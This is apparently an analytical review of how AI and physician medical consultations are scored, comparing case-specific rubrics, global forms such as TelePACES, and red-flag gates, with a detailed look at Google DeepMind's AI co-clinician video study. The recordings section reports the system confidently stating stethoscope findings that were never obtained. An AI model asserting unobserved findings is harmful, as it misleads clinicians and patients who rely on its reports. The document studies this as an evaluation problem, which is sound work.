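The companion paper also puts computing costs at about $15,000 for generating the notes and $10,000 for scoring them, or around $3,600 for each version of the scribe. At $100 an hour, the clinicians' time was worth about $92,000, enough to test another 25 versions. That was a one-off cost, though, so it matters less the more often a team reuses the rubrics.

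Given these numbers, clinician-written rubrics look impractical for 5,000 cases but quite practical for the 100 or so scenarios in a typical study with patient actors. At 67 minutes per case, 100 scenarios would take about 112 hours. Rubrics for interviews might well take longer to write than rubrics for notes, since clinicians would also have to decide which questions matter.

Clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions, and telling a doctor's personal anecdotes apart from the patient's history. Long behavioral health conversations and oncology cases with complicated medication took the most time. One clinician said that rubrics "tended to be very generic", especially for treatment plans. A rubric written for a single case can therefore still be generic if the clinician can't specify what good care would be.

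### Who writes and who scores

A rubric needs an author and a scorer, and either can be a clinician or a language model. Shah, Hines and colleagues assess the four combinations as follows:

| Author | Scorer | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Clinician | Most valid, but too expensive to repeat often |
| Clinician | Model | Keeps expert judgement in the criteria and makes scoring cheap |
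| Model | Model | Cheapest, and suited to routine checks on new versions |
| Model | Clinician | Inefficient, because experts spend their time on the less valuable job |

They tested only the two combinations in which a model does the scoring. Scoring by clinicians would probably be expensive, because the seven versions produced about 57,600 notes, and a clinician who spent five minutes on each would need 4,800 hours.

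Shah, Hines and colleagues recommend using model-written rubrics for most routine testing and clinician-written ones to check that the model's scores still make sense. They don't know what the best mix would be.

The fourth combination may deserve more credit than they give it. A clinician who reads an interview while scoring it might notice a dangerous omission that isn't on the list, whereas a model that checks only the listed criteria isn't asked to report one.

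In practice the roles often overlap. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, a model drafts each rubric from the case and the original doctor's reply. Physicians then revise it until they approve, removing criteria that fit only that doctor's wording. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses one model to turn physicians' advice into criteria and another to apply them, so the medical content still comes from human doctors. Shah, Hines and colleagues gave o3 only the transcript and the patient's records, without a doctor's answer to work from.

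### Language models and general forms

All of this scoring used criteria written for one case. A global form leaves more to the scorer's judgement, and even human reviewers can disagree badly when they use one. Shah, Hines and colleagues point to near-zero agreement among emergency department staff who used the PDQI-9, a nine-item form for rating any medical note. Two reviewers' totals for the same note had a correlation of 0.07. The nine items were still highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha 0.93), so each reviewer apparently formed a clear overall impression of a note, but these impressions differed between reviewers. The reviewers had no training in the form, which may have worsened the disagreement.

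More recent studies of AI-written documents also found low agreement with versions of this form. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, two doctors gave identical marks 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.19. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators were within one point at least 96% of the time on every item, but the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. The ICC is close to 1 when reviewers give each note the same score and good notes score differently from bad ones. If nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5, reviewers will rarely differ by more than a point, but their marks are little help in telling which notes are better.

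The Master Interview Rating Scale is the best-known general form for interviews in this research. Each of its 28 items, such as how well the interviewer avoids jargon, is rated from 1 to 5. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) had four language models apply the scale to ten recorded interviews, for which experts had agreed on 174 scores.

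The models matched the experts' exact score 27% to 44% of the time and came within one point 67% to 87% of the time. The second range is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that always answered 4 would be within a point whenever the experts gave a 3, 4 or 5. GPT-4o was almost perfectly consistent when it scored the same interviews five times, so a model can be consistent and still often disagree with experts.

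The models did better on concrete behaviours than on items that called for subtle judgement. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored pacing and body language from the videos, and its scores tended to be lower where the experts' were higher. These models are old, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do.

*AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (2026) reported much better results with 25 items from the same scale. GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro scored interviews by seven students and doctors with a simulated patient who had weak legs. Their scores correlated with the average of five physicians' scores at 0.90 and 0.87, respectively. They took about four and three minutes per transcript, compared with ten for a physician.

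Seven interviews about one patient is a very small sample. The published confidence interval for the first correlation, 0.78 to 0.96, fits 25 data points, so the researchers seem to have correlated the 25 items rather than the seven people. The seven people's total scores have a similar correlation, 0.92, but with only seven people, the confidence interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.99.

The paper also describes the models as more reliable than the physicians, because the models' ICCs were 0.77 and 0.82 and the physicians' was 0.38. This compares the agreement among one model's repeated scores with the agreement among five different physicians. An equivalent test would have one physician score the same transcript five times.

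### Too generous, then too strict

Two studies at a Japanese medical university show that a model's scoring standards can be unstable. Both used a six-part OSCE form with a six-point scale. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (2025), GPT-4 gave 11 students a median total of 30, while physicians gave them 24. The ICC for the totals was zero. However, the physicians watched videos, while GPT-4 had only transcripts and notes.

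In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (2026), the educators and models scored the same 40 transcripts, and this time the models were stricter than the educators. Two educators, after discussing their differences, gave an average of 5.18 out of 6, while Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 4.09 and GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 3.68. On patient management, GPT-5.2 scored more than two points below the educators. The ICCs were 0.22 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5.2.

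The educators' scores were a weak standard. Before their discussion, their ICC was only 0.14, and one marked more than a point higher than the other on average. This type of ICC is lower when one reviewer marks more harshly, even if both rank everyone in the same order. Gemini's ranking of the interviews correlated moderately with the educators' (0.62), so Gemini could be more useful for comparing interviews than for deciding who passes.

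*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both checklist scores and general ratings for the same interviews. Ninety-two students in Beijing each interviewed a simulated patient with a fever, diarrhoea or a cough. DeepSeek-V3 and one of ten teachers scored each interview on about 40 history-taking items and ten broader communication criteria. Agreement between model and teacher (ICC) was 0.54 for history taking and 0.29 for communication.

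That fits the idea that models are better at checking whether something happened than at judging how well it was done. But the teachers gave almost everyone a very high communication score, and this bunching near the maximum may explain some of the difference. Total scores were also bunched near the top, with a median of 93 out of 100 from the model and 94 from the teachers. Gao and colleagues estimate that the overall ICC of 0.51 would have been about 0.72 with a normal spread of ability. Differences in strictness between teachers accounted for 37% of the otherwise unexplained variation in their total scores and 52% in their communication scores.

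### Facts on the list, and errors that aren't

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that models grade more easily when the criteria state the facts. They used 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct and one false answer. How well a grader told the two apart depended heavily on the model when the rubric was generic, but weaker models caught up when the rubrics were highly specific. On the hardest pairs, removing the criteria that checked particular facts raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

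Shah, Hines and colleagues argue that case-specific rubrics catch invented details in notes because each criterion refers to something in the consultation. That works when the invented detail contradicts a criterion. If the scribe correctly records the new blood pressure dose and then adds a drug the patient has never taken, the note still meets the criterion about the dose.

Farrow and colleagues tested this kind of failure by inserting a single error into otherwise unchanged answers from HealthBench and two other medical tests. The scores often stayed the same, and in one example the error was a dose a hundred times too high. Rubrics did worst with errors their writers couldn't have anticipated. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking claims against medical references both helped, but each also flagged some of the original answers.

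Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample of 117 altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of verdicts, the reviewer said the error would have changed the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of answers. If each had said yes at random 80.3% of the time, they would have agreed on 68.4%, so their agreement about which errors mattered was barely better than chance.

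## May 2026: building case-specific rubrics for video consultations

The physicians who wrote the rubrics for AI co-clinician, a Google DeepMind system that interviews patients over live video, had to decide in advance which omissions would matter. Doctors can disagree about how serious an error is even after seeing it, and deciding in advance may be harder. The system's Talker speaks to the patient, while its Clinical Planner tracks symptoms and directs what the Talker asks or examines next.

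Shah and colleagues (not the group behind the scribe study) built 20 cases with physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and at Stanford University. Ten resident physicians played the patients and scored the calls afterwards. The researchers wanted doctors in these roles because a patient on video has to show an illness as well as describe it. Some signs, such as laboured breathing, are visible from the start, while others appear only if the doctor asks the patient to do something, such as raise an arm.

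### The case template

Every case follows the same template. The table shows how it works for a 32-year-old construction worker with a torn rotator cuff, the group of muscles and tendons that steadies the shoulder.

| Part of the template | Shoulder case |
|---|---|
| Chief concern | Two weeks of worsening pain after lifting heavy plywood |
| What the patient offers at first | The pain is somewhere in his upper back |
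| What he reveals only if pressed | It gets worse when he lifts his arm |
| True diagnosis | A tear of the supraspinatus, the muscle that starts lifting the arm sideways |
| Dangerous alternatives | A heart attack, or a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery |
| Scripted examination findings | Normal spine; weakness and pain when he holds the arm up against resistance |
| Where he should be treated | At home |

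Other cases have a threshold for sending the patient to an emergency department. The script links the facts that patients hold back to particular decisions. In this case, learning that it hurts to lift the arm should shift the doctor's attention from the back to the shoulder.

Shah and colleagues argue that written cases can make an AI system look better than it is, because they describe examination findings in words. When a case mentions "weakness on lifting the arm", the system already has the result of the examination. On video, it has to choose the test, explain it and notice that the arm is weak.

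The team acted out the cases and revised them to remove accidental hints, even out the difficulty and make sure a reasonable doctor could discover the essential findings. Without this last step, a rubric might penalise doctors for missing something no sensible question would have uncovered.

The rubric for the printed shoulder case requires the doctor to ask about chest pain, but the patient's notes still don't include an answer, so the actor would have to improvise one. The sample dialogue doesn't mention chest pain either. The doctor in it finds the torn muscle within a few lines and would score zero for red flags.

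### Three steps to a rubric

The physicians first chose six domains, the areas of skill that every rubric would cover: history taking, physical examination, clinical reasoning, communication, treatment, and a combined domain for red flags and triage (deciding how urgently the patient needs care and where). By the time of scoring, red flags and triage had been separated, making seven domains. The split seems sensible, since a cautious doctor can send someone to hospital without having asked the right questions.

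Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) write in *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the project, that the study assessed "over 140 aspects of consultation skill". This figure comes from the paper's 140 comparisons, which cover the same seven domains in each of 20 cases.

Next, the physicians wrote criteria for each case, which had to meet three conditions:

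- **Observable.** A reviewer can check the criterion from the recording alone. "Guides patient through the test" qualifies, but "suspects a torn muscle" doesn't unless the doctor says so.
- **Consequential.** Leaving the step out could plausibly change the assessment, the triage or the treatment.
- **Open to different styles.** Doctors can use their own words and ask in their own order.

The second condition addresses the old complaint that checklists reward thoroughness for its own sake.

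The physicians also distinguished "non-negotiable" elements from "flexible" ones. Non-negotiable elements are critical safety steps, such as recognising an emergency, recommending urgent care when needed and avoiding advice that is dangerous for the particular patient. Flexible elements include the wording, the order of questions and the depth of counselling.

For the scores of 0, 1 and 2, Shah and colleagues publish anchors, or descriptions of what each score means, in all seven domains. Five of them are, in short:

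| Domain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | Doesn't ask about the symptom | Mentions it without detail | Explores its timing, severity, triggers and so on |
| Physical examination | Doesn't examine, or tries something impossible over video | Notices some findings but misses important ones | Adapts the examination to video and states the findings clearly |
| Treatment | No plan, or an unsafe one | A generic or incomplete plan | Evidence-based steps that suit the case |
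| Triage | Ignores the urgency or wrongly reassures | Suggests an evaluation but not how soon or where | Chooses the right place and explains why |
| Red flags | Misses them | Asks about one but not all | Rules out all the critical ones |

These anchors are the same in every case, so the scoring is still partly global. The reviewer looks for a particular shoulder test, as the criterion specifies, but must also judge whether the doctor explained the findings "clearly". Unlike in TelePACES, however, the anchors describe every possible score.

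Finally, the team tried the rubrics out with a trained actor and rewrote criteria that were ambiguous, redundant or unable to capture important differences. It then produced a scoring manual and had the raters score the same consultations and resolve their disagreements, much as PACES examiners do before candidates arrive. The rubrics and manual stayed fixed throughout the study.

### Fever, chills and injected drugs

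In a back pain case, for example, the red-flag criterion required the doctor to ask about fever, chills and injection drug use. Most back pain is a strain that gets better by itself, but occasionally the cause is a spinal infection, which can lead to paralysis. Fever and chills suggest an infection, and injecting drugs can carry bacteria into the blood.

A doctor who asks about fever and chills but not drug use gets one point out of two. Patients are probably least likely to volunteer their drug use, so the question the doctor skipped could be the most useful.

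Shah and colleagues wanted brief safety questions, such as "Any fever, chills or injected drugs?", to get full marks. The history-taking anchors are stricter and reserve 2 points for a full exploration of the symptom. A short question can therefore get one point or two, depending on its domain.

Medical schools have used similar cases over video. In *Training future clinicians in telehealth competencies*, students had 20 minutes to tell a strained lower back from something more serious by asking about red flags and testing movement and strength.

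### Fourteen criteria for one shoulder

The rotator cuff rubric shows what these rules produce in practice.

| Domain | Criteria | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | How the injury happened and which movements hurt; whether the pain comes from the spine or the shoulder; numbness, weakness or instability | 6 |
| Physical examination | "Empty can" test; tenderness of the back; tenderness of the shoulder joint; active range of motion; passive range of motion | 10 |
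| Clinical reasoning | Recognises the supraspinatus tear; avoids unnecessary imaging or a misdiagnosis of muscle strain | 4 |
| Communication | Explains the injury and the expected recovery time | 2 |
| Treatment | Physical therapy, painkillers and ice | 2 |
| Triage | Treatment at home | 2 |
| Red flags | Rules out chest pain and a history of heart or blood vessel problems | 2 |
| **Total** | **14 criteria** | **28** |

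(The published rubric leaves the points for passive range of motion blank. The total here assumes 2, as for every other criterion.)

The patient's answers to the history questions lead the doctor to suspect the shoulder rather than the back, and the examination then confirms that the shoulder is the source. In the empty can test, the patient holds his arm out as if pouring from a can and tries to keep it up against resistance. The doctor can't push down on the arm over video, so in the sample dialogue the doctor asks the patient to hold a water bottle. Active range of motion is how far the patient can move the arm himself, and passive range is how far it moves when someone or something else moves it. This patient has full passive movement but pain when he lifts the arm himself, which suggests an injured muscle or tendon rather than a stiff joint.

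Some of the criteria are hard to score. "Avoids unnecessary imaging or misdiagnosis as simple muscle strain" combines two errors, and the anchors for clinical reasoning don't cover a doctor who makes only one. A red-flag question about numbness and weakness appears under history taking, so the red-flag score doesn't include all the red flags.

The team tried to reduce double counting across domains, for example by separating clinical reasoning from counselling. A doctor who makes the right diagnosis but explains it badly should lose points only for the explanation. The printed rubric doesn't entirely achieve this. A doctor who decides that the patient has strained a muscle loses two points for failing to recognise the tear, two for misdiagnosing a strain and two for not explaining the tear. The doctor therefore loses six points for one mistake, compared with two for forgetting to rule out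 a heart attack.

### Asthma, depression, angina and myasthenia

Ten of the 28 points in the shoulder case are for examination. In other cases, the essential step may be a question, a demonstration or a referral. Shah and colleagues' examples of what AI co-clinician did well and badly show how much the requirements vary.

The patient with asthma didn't shake the inhaler, held it several inches from the mouth and breathed in at the wrong moment. AI co-clinician asked for a demonstration, noticed these errors and coached the patient through the correct technique. A doctor who only asked which inhaler the patient used could have taken a good medication history without learning why the medicine wasn't working.

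For the patient with depression, the critical step was to ask about self-harm, and AI co-clinician didn't do this adequately. A warm, attentive conversation about low mood could easily score well on a global form even if it left out that question.

Unstable angina, in which the heart suddenly gets too little blood, is an emergency. AI co-clinician routinely ended these calls early and insisted that the patient go to the emergency room. Shah and colleagues count it as a failure that it wouldn't recommend specific tests, such as a heart tracing or repeated blood tests for heart damage. That is debatable, because the hospital would presumably run those tests whatever the video doctor had said, and the treatment anchors list a transfer to the emergency department as an example of an appropriate step.

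Myasthenia gravis makes muscles tire unusually quickly, often starting with those that move the eyes. AI co-clinician was right to try to test the patient's eye movements, but it said "follow my finger" when it had no finger to show. The anchors give no credit for an examination that can't work over video. AI co-clinician did better in one recorded session. The patient held both arms out only briefly, so it asked for 30 seconds, and the arms began to drift. The brief attempt missed the problem, but it would have earned credit under a criterion that said only "tests arm strength".

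### How a total hides a missed red flag

The score for each domain is the sum of its criterion scores, and the total is the sum of the domain scores. A doctor who did everything right in the shoulder case except ask about chest pain and heart problems would score 26 out of 28, or 93%.

With *n* criteria worth the same number of points, missing one loses 1/*n* of the total, so the penalty for a dangerous omission shrinks as the rubric gets longer. It would be 20% with five criteria but only 5% with 20. Adding detail to a rubric can therefore make it describe a consultation better while making the total score a weaker sign that the consultation was unsafe.

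As the paper describes the scoring, calling an element "non-negotiable" had no effect on the total. The printed rubric doesn't mark any criterion as non-negotiable, and no rule caps the score of a doctor who misses a non-negotiable element, so a doctor can make up the points for a missed heart attack question by checking the patient's back for tenderness. The label may still have influenced which criteria the physicians included and how strictly the raters scored them.

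### Separate scores, weights and gates

Several methods can prevent this. The table applies them to three invented doctors, each otherwise perfect. The third diagnoses a muscle strain and loses the six points described above.

| Scoring method | Skips the chest pain and heart questions | Skips passive range of motion | Diagnoses a muscle strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 93% | 93% | 79% |
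| Average of the seven domains | 86% | 97% | 71% |
| Red-flag criterion counts five times | 72% | 94% | 83% |
| Missing the red flag sets the total to zero | 0% | 93% | 79% |
| Red-flag domain alone | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The simplest remedy is to report the red-flag domain separately, as Shah and colleagues did. This let them see how often each doctor or AI system missed red flags, which the totals partly hid. But a domain with one criterion can only score 0, 50 or 100% in a single case, so this approach needs a fair number of cases. It also requires keeping the domain separate, but Nagda and colleagues later reduced the seven domains to five and put red flags under history taking. In their gastritis rubric, a doctor who skips the red-flag screening but asks everything else still gets 83% for history taking.

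Weighting some criteria more heavily still produces a single score. If the red-flag criterion in the shoulder case counts *w* times as much as each of the others, a doctor who misses only that one scores 13/(13 + *w*). It has to count six times as much to bring the score below 70%. At 13 times, the score falls to 50%, but so does the score of a doctor who only asks about chest pain and heart problems.

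Small increases in weight change scores very little. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives medical safety and numerical accuracy 1.25 times the weight of its other categories. Removing these weights changed an answer's total by an average of 0.009 on a scale that runs to 2. In the shoulder case, a weight of 1.25 would lower the score from 93% to 91%. *LiveMedBench* uses a much wider range of weights, from −10 to +10, and gives the extreme values to details on which a patient's life could depend.

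A gate is a scoring rule under which good work elsewhere can't make up for a particular failure. In *GAPS*, a test on lung cancer, any critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient mustn't take, sets the score for that question to zero. Leaving out a "must-have" element only loses points, so the gate applies to dangerous statements but probably not to a question the AI failed to ask.

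To pass PACES, candidates need 126 marks out of 168 overall and must also pass each of the seven skills, according to MRCP(UK) (2024), which runs the exam. Six of the skills have pass marks between 58% and 69%, but the pass mark for maintaining patient welfare is 28 out of 32, or 88%. MRCP(UK)'s *Pass marks explained* lists the same marks for the 2026 exams. TelePACES uses the PACES questions but not the pass marks.

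Other exams for human trainees are stricter still. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes one for health workers in Nigeria learning to fit hormonal coils, who needed 80% of the ordinary steps and every critical one. Treating critical items separately may also be closer to how examiners think. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025) found that physiotherapy students' scores on 14 safety items predicted whether examiners would pass them, and that total scores did not significantly improve the prediction.

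### The price of a gate

Exam researchers call a score compensatory if strong parts can make up for weak ones, and conjunctive if the candidate has to pass every part. *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (Homer and Russell, 2021) explains that many medical schools add a conjunctive rule that students must pass a minimum number of stations, usually to prevent too much compensation. But compensatory scores tend to be more reliable, according to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*.

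The shoulder case shows why. If a reviewer doesn't notice a quick question about chest pain, a plain total falls from 100% to 93%, but a gated total falls to zero. Each added gate also makes a zero more likely. A careful doctor who remembers each of three critical questions 95% of the time will ask all three in only 86% of consultations.

A gate also makes it much more important to choose the right criteria. Few doctors would object to a gate that requires asking a depressed patient about self-harm. The shoulder case is less clear. The patient is 32 and has had pain for two weeks since lifting plywood, so a heart attack is unlikely, and some good doctors might not ask about one. Taking off two points for that omission is reasonable, but a score of zero would be hard to defend.

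Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, suggest a compromise. Before anyone sees the AI system's answers, the case writers list the errors and omissions that would be critical to safety. A reviewer who finds one flags it, noting the criterion and the words that violated it. The flag appears next to the score without changing it, so readers can see the error even when the score is high, and a single disputed flag doesn't invalidate the score.

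Their proposal also caps the score for seeking information at 2 out of 5 if a doctor or AI system never asks for an essential piece of information, however many other good questions they ask. A question counts as essential only if the facts available at the time justify it, so case writers can't demand it just because they know the diagnosis. Asking earns credit even if the patient can't answer. Reviewers record each underlying error once and link any further deductions to it, which would show that the doctor who diagnosed a muscle strain had made one mistake rather than three.

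Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether reviewers would agree on the flags. For a study like that of Shah and colleagues, flags look more useful than a gate because nobody has to pass or fail. Researchers could report the number of cases, out of 20, in which each system missed something critical.

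## May 2026: both scores applied to the same consultations

After every call, the resident who had played the patient filled in both the case-specific rubric and TelePACES. Differences between the two scores therefore can't come from different patients, conversations or reviewers.

As in the Ottawa exams, one score may have influenced the other, so the two are probably closer together than they would have been with separate reviewers.

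### 120 video calls

Shah and colleagues ran 120 calls between October 2025 and February 2026, 30 in each of four arms. Residents talked to AI co-clinician, the same system without its Clinical Planner, GPT-Realtime (a voice model from OpenAI) or a PCP. One resident played each of the 20 cases, and a second resident repeated ten of them. Each resident played a case four times, once per arm, in random order.

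Three board-certified academic internists took the 30 physician calls. They didn't know the diagnoses, but they knew that the study compared them with AI, and doctors tend to do better when they know someone is assessing them. Three doctors are also a small sample of PCPs, and these three were probably better than average.

In every arm, the resident heard a voice and saw a transcript but no face. The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, but not which AI system they were talking to. They trained at the same two centres as the physicians, so some may have been rating senior colleagues. The physicians averaged 99% on a question about how professionally the doctor explained things. Any favouritism would probably affect scores on that question more than on a criterion about whether the patient did a particular shoulder test.

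GPT-Realtime was at a disadvantage because it can't watch continuous video. The researchers let it request still images from the call instead. They also repeated a few AI calls that timed out or broke off, so those failures didn't lower either score.

### Red flags, treatment and past illnesses

The table shows all seven case-specific domains and selected TelePACES items. TelePACES ratings are converted to percentages, with 1 on the five-point scale as 0% and 5 as 100%. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

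| | AI co-clinician | PCPs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case-specific rubric** | | | |
| Triage | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| History taking | 80% | 93% | 13 |
| Clinical reasoning | 75% | 90% | 15 |
| Communication and counselling | 75% | 92% | 17 |
| Treatment steps | 69% | 88% | 19 |
| Red flags | 67% | 87% | 20 |
| Physical examination | 51% | 73% | 22 |
| **TelePACES** | | | |
| Management plan | 82% | 90% | 8 |
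| Differential diagnosis | 73% | 84% | 11 |
| Empathy | 73% | 93% | 20 |
| Systems review (symptoms elsewhere in the body) | 68% | 93% | 25 |
| Checking the patient's understanding | 64% | 93% | 28 |
| Past medical history | 39% | 93% | 53 |

Shah and colleagues see a mismatch between the results of the two forms. AI co-clinician came fairly close to the physicians on diagnosis and management on TelePACES, but on the case-specific rubrics it missed red flags and essential treatment steps more often than physicians with similar global ratings did.

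The red-flag averages are consistent with one two-point criterion per call, or 60 points per arm. If so, AI co-clinician earned 40 points and the physicians earned 52. AI co-clinician could have lost its 20 points over anywhere from ten calls, if it missed the red flags completely in each, to 20 calls, if it asked about some but not all of them. For the physicians, the range is four to eight calls. The averages don't show whether the misses were partial or complete, which could matter a great deal to a patient.

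The paper also calls AI co-clinician "statistically non-inferior" to the physicians in communication, although the AI scored 17 points lower. Non-inferiority normally means that a shortfall is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and the paper doesn't mention a margin in its statistical methods. With only 30 calls per arm, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal.

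### 72, 49 and 19

The physicians scored higher in 72 of the 140 comparisons by case and domain, AI co-clinician scored higher in 19, and 49 were ties.

In Google DeepMind's announcement, Karthikesalingam and colleagues add ties to AI co-clinician's wins and correctly report that it was comparable to or better than PCPs in 68 of 140 areas. By the same method, the PCPs were comparable to or better than AI co-clinician in 121. Ties occur easily because half the cases had only one call per arm and some domains have a single criterion. AI co-clinician and a PCP also tie when both miss the red flags.

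The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* repeats the figure of 68. It also reports that physicians did better in all seven areas, although the triage scores were identical. Both accounts cover the case-specific results but leave out the TelePACES results, which showed the largest gap in the study.

AI co-clinician beat GPT-Realtime in 100 of the 140 comparisons, tied in 32 and lost eight. Removing the Clinical Planner reduced AI co-clinician's red-flag score from 67% to 18% and its score for past medical history from 39% to 10%. Actors found that this version ended calls sooner and left more of the work to in-person doctors. Both forms could therefore detect a large change in the software.

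### What the recordings showed

Team members watched the recordings to find out why the scores differed. Some of the examinations went well. AI co-clinician had a patient with a gallbladder problem press below the right ribs while breathing in. The patient's breath caught, a classic sign of an inflamed gallbladder. In another case, it spotted bumps on the patient's knuckles, then asked the patient to raise both arms and stand up from a chair, which revealed weakness. Together, the bumps and weakness pointed to dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease.

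The failures included the missing self-harm questions in the depression case. AI co-clinician recognised the typical band of a shingles rash but didn't ask the questions needed to rule out other infections. When a patient with pancreatitis pointed to the navel, AI co-clinician took this to mean the upper abdomen, which affected its later questions.

In the same case, it inferred that the patient had rebound tenderness, which is pain that worsens when someone presses on the belly and lets go, without asking any further questions to confirm it. In other calls it confidently reported stethoscope findings, though nobody had used a stethoscope. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" because the system fills in the findings expected from the rest of the case. They consider it a new safety risk.

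### Why a fluent AI system might get good marks

Decent evidence supports global ratings in human exams, including the surgical study by Regehr and colleagues. But Shah and colleagues argue that this evidence may not carry over to AI. The physicians in their recordings became less fluent when they were less confident about a condition, so an observer could learn something about their clinical ability from their hesitation. AI co-clinician stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions.

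If that is generally true, a global rating could work well for people but badly for AI, even with the same careful reviewers. A reviewer might reasonably take a smooth, well-organised history as a sign of competence in a medical student, but it is much weaker evidence of competence in a language model, since these models can talk fluently about almost anything.

This argument is plausible, but it rests on a review of recordings that included only three physicians. Another of the paper's examples is mainly about text chat. A patient with severe lung disease might never type that they are struggling to breathe, so a polite and thorough chatbot could get a good global rating while missing an emergency. A reviewer scoring the same transcript with a case-specific rubric would notice the missed emergency only if the rubric had a criterion for breathlessness.

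The published averages allow a rough test of whether fluency misleads people who use the global form. If it does, AI co-clinician should do better on TelePACES, relative to its case-specific score, than the physicians do. Shah and colleagues don't give a TelePACES total, so the table uses the simple average of the 13 items in their main results table.

| | TelePACES average | Case-specific total | Difference |
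|---|---|---|---|
| PCPs | 93% | 85% | 8 |
| AI co-clinician | 75% | 69% | 6 |
| GPT-Realtime | 47% | 35% | 12 |
| AI co-clinician without Planner | 41% | 25% | 16 |

AI co-clinician trailed the physicians by 18.5 points on TelePACES and 16.6 on the case-specific rubrics, so the overall score on the global form didn't make it look closer to the physicians. The four arms ranked in the same order on both forms.

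The two weaker AI systems fit the argument better, since their TelePACES scores were 12 and 16 points higher than their case-specific scores. GPT-Realtime averaged 60% for empathy but only 36% for differential diagnosis. However, the two scales aren't interchangeable, and a bad consultation may earn points more easily on one of them. A better test, which the paper doesn't include, would use the paired scores from all 120 calls to check whether AI consultations had lower case-specific scores than physicians' consultations with the same global rating.

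Another, simpler possible explanation for the contrast between management and treatment is that the residents combined triage and treatment into a single mark, since a management plan covers both where the patient should go and what treatment they should have. AI co-clinician was level with the physicians on triage and 19 points behind on treatment steps. The average of those gaps is just under ten points, and its gap on the TelePACES management item was eight. If so, the global mark was about right, but nobody could tell from it that the treatment steps needed work.

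### The 53-point gap

AI co-clinician scored 39% for past medical history, which corresponds to an average rating of about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the physicians. Their case-specific history scores were only 13 points apart.

The case-specific rubrics cover only what their writers thought mattered for each patient. The shoulder rubric, for instance, covers heart and blood vessel problems but no other past illnesses. It also gives points for recommending anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can be dangerous for people with stomach ulcers or kidney disease. The case notes mention neither condition, so a doctor who recommended the drugs without asking about either would get full marks for treatment, even though doing the same in practice would eventually harm a real patient.

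The TelePACES item on past medical history applies whether or not the history turns out to matter. That can reward needless questions, but here it showed that the system rarely asked about past illnesses, which the case-specific rubrics mostly didn't show. An item that applies to every case is a sensible way to look for a problem that occurs across cases.

TelePACES also lets reviewers answer that they can't rate a history item, that it doesn't apply or that the doctor didn't perform it. If the researchers had excluded those answers from the average, a doctor could have avoided a low mark by never asking. The published averages are consistent with 30 numerical ratings per arm, so omissions apparently did count. Human candidates score zero for a skill they don't demonstrate, according to the examiners' guide from the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the United Kingdom.

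### Missing questions on the global form

None of the 16 questions on the printed TelePACES form covers physical examination, "red-flag screening" or "appropriate escalation", although a caption in the paper describes the form as covering the last two. Physical examination and red flags were the two case-specific domains in which AI co-clinician trailed by the most. The global form may have missed these problems because it had no questions about them, rather than because its questions were general.

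The items on past medical history and systems review support this explanation. Questions about fever, weight loss or numbness would normally belong in a systems review, and AI co-clinician's gap there was 25 points, slightly more than its gap on red flags. So where TelePACES did have a relevant question, the residents gave AI co-clinician low marks, however fluent it was. (The printed form also asks about the presenting complaint and medication history, but the paper gives no results for those two questions.)

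The human PACES exam gives candidates separate marks for examining the patient and for identifying physical signs, but TelePACES has questions from the other five skills only. It also lacks the AMIE studies' additional questions on diagnosis and management, which covered escalation and false statements. Shah and colleagues' TelePACES results are therefore weak evidence for questioning the global scores in those earlier studies.

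*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses one of several general forms with broader coverage. It had ten language models act as health assistants in the same 1,200 simulated scenarios. The assistants could book appointments and handle prescriptions. A panel of language models scored every conversation on the same 102 criteria, which included safety and triage. The models differed most on triage, where pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%. Many assistants carried out a request, such as booking an appointment, without first asking about the symptoms behind it.

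That is good evidence that a general form can reveal a safety problem, although the patients were simulated and the scorers were language models. Clinicians' scores were within one point of the panel's 79% to 93% of the time, but agreement within one point is a loose test on a five-point scale.

Nagda and colleagues later added general questions about observation and guided examination to the form for their video study. AMIE scored 72% for guiding examinations, compared with 39% for the physicians. A general question can therefore also reveal a large difference in examination skills.

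But coverage is probably only part of the explanation. When Farrow and colleagues scored medical answers with a generic rubric, the criteria on factual accuracy and adherence to guidelines accounted for most of its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while those on relevance and completeness contributed little. So the subject of a criterion matters even in a generic rubric. The generic rubric still did worse than the rubrics that stated the relevant facts.

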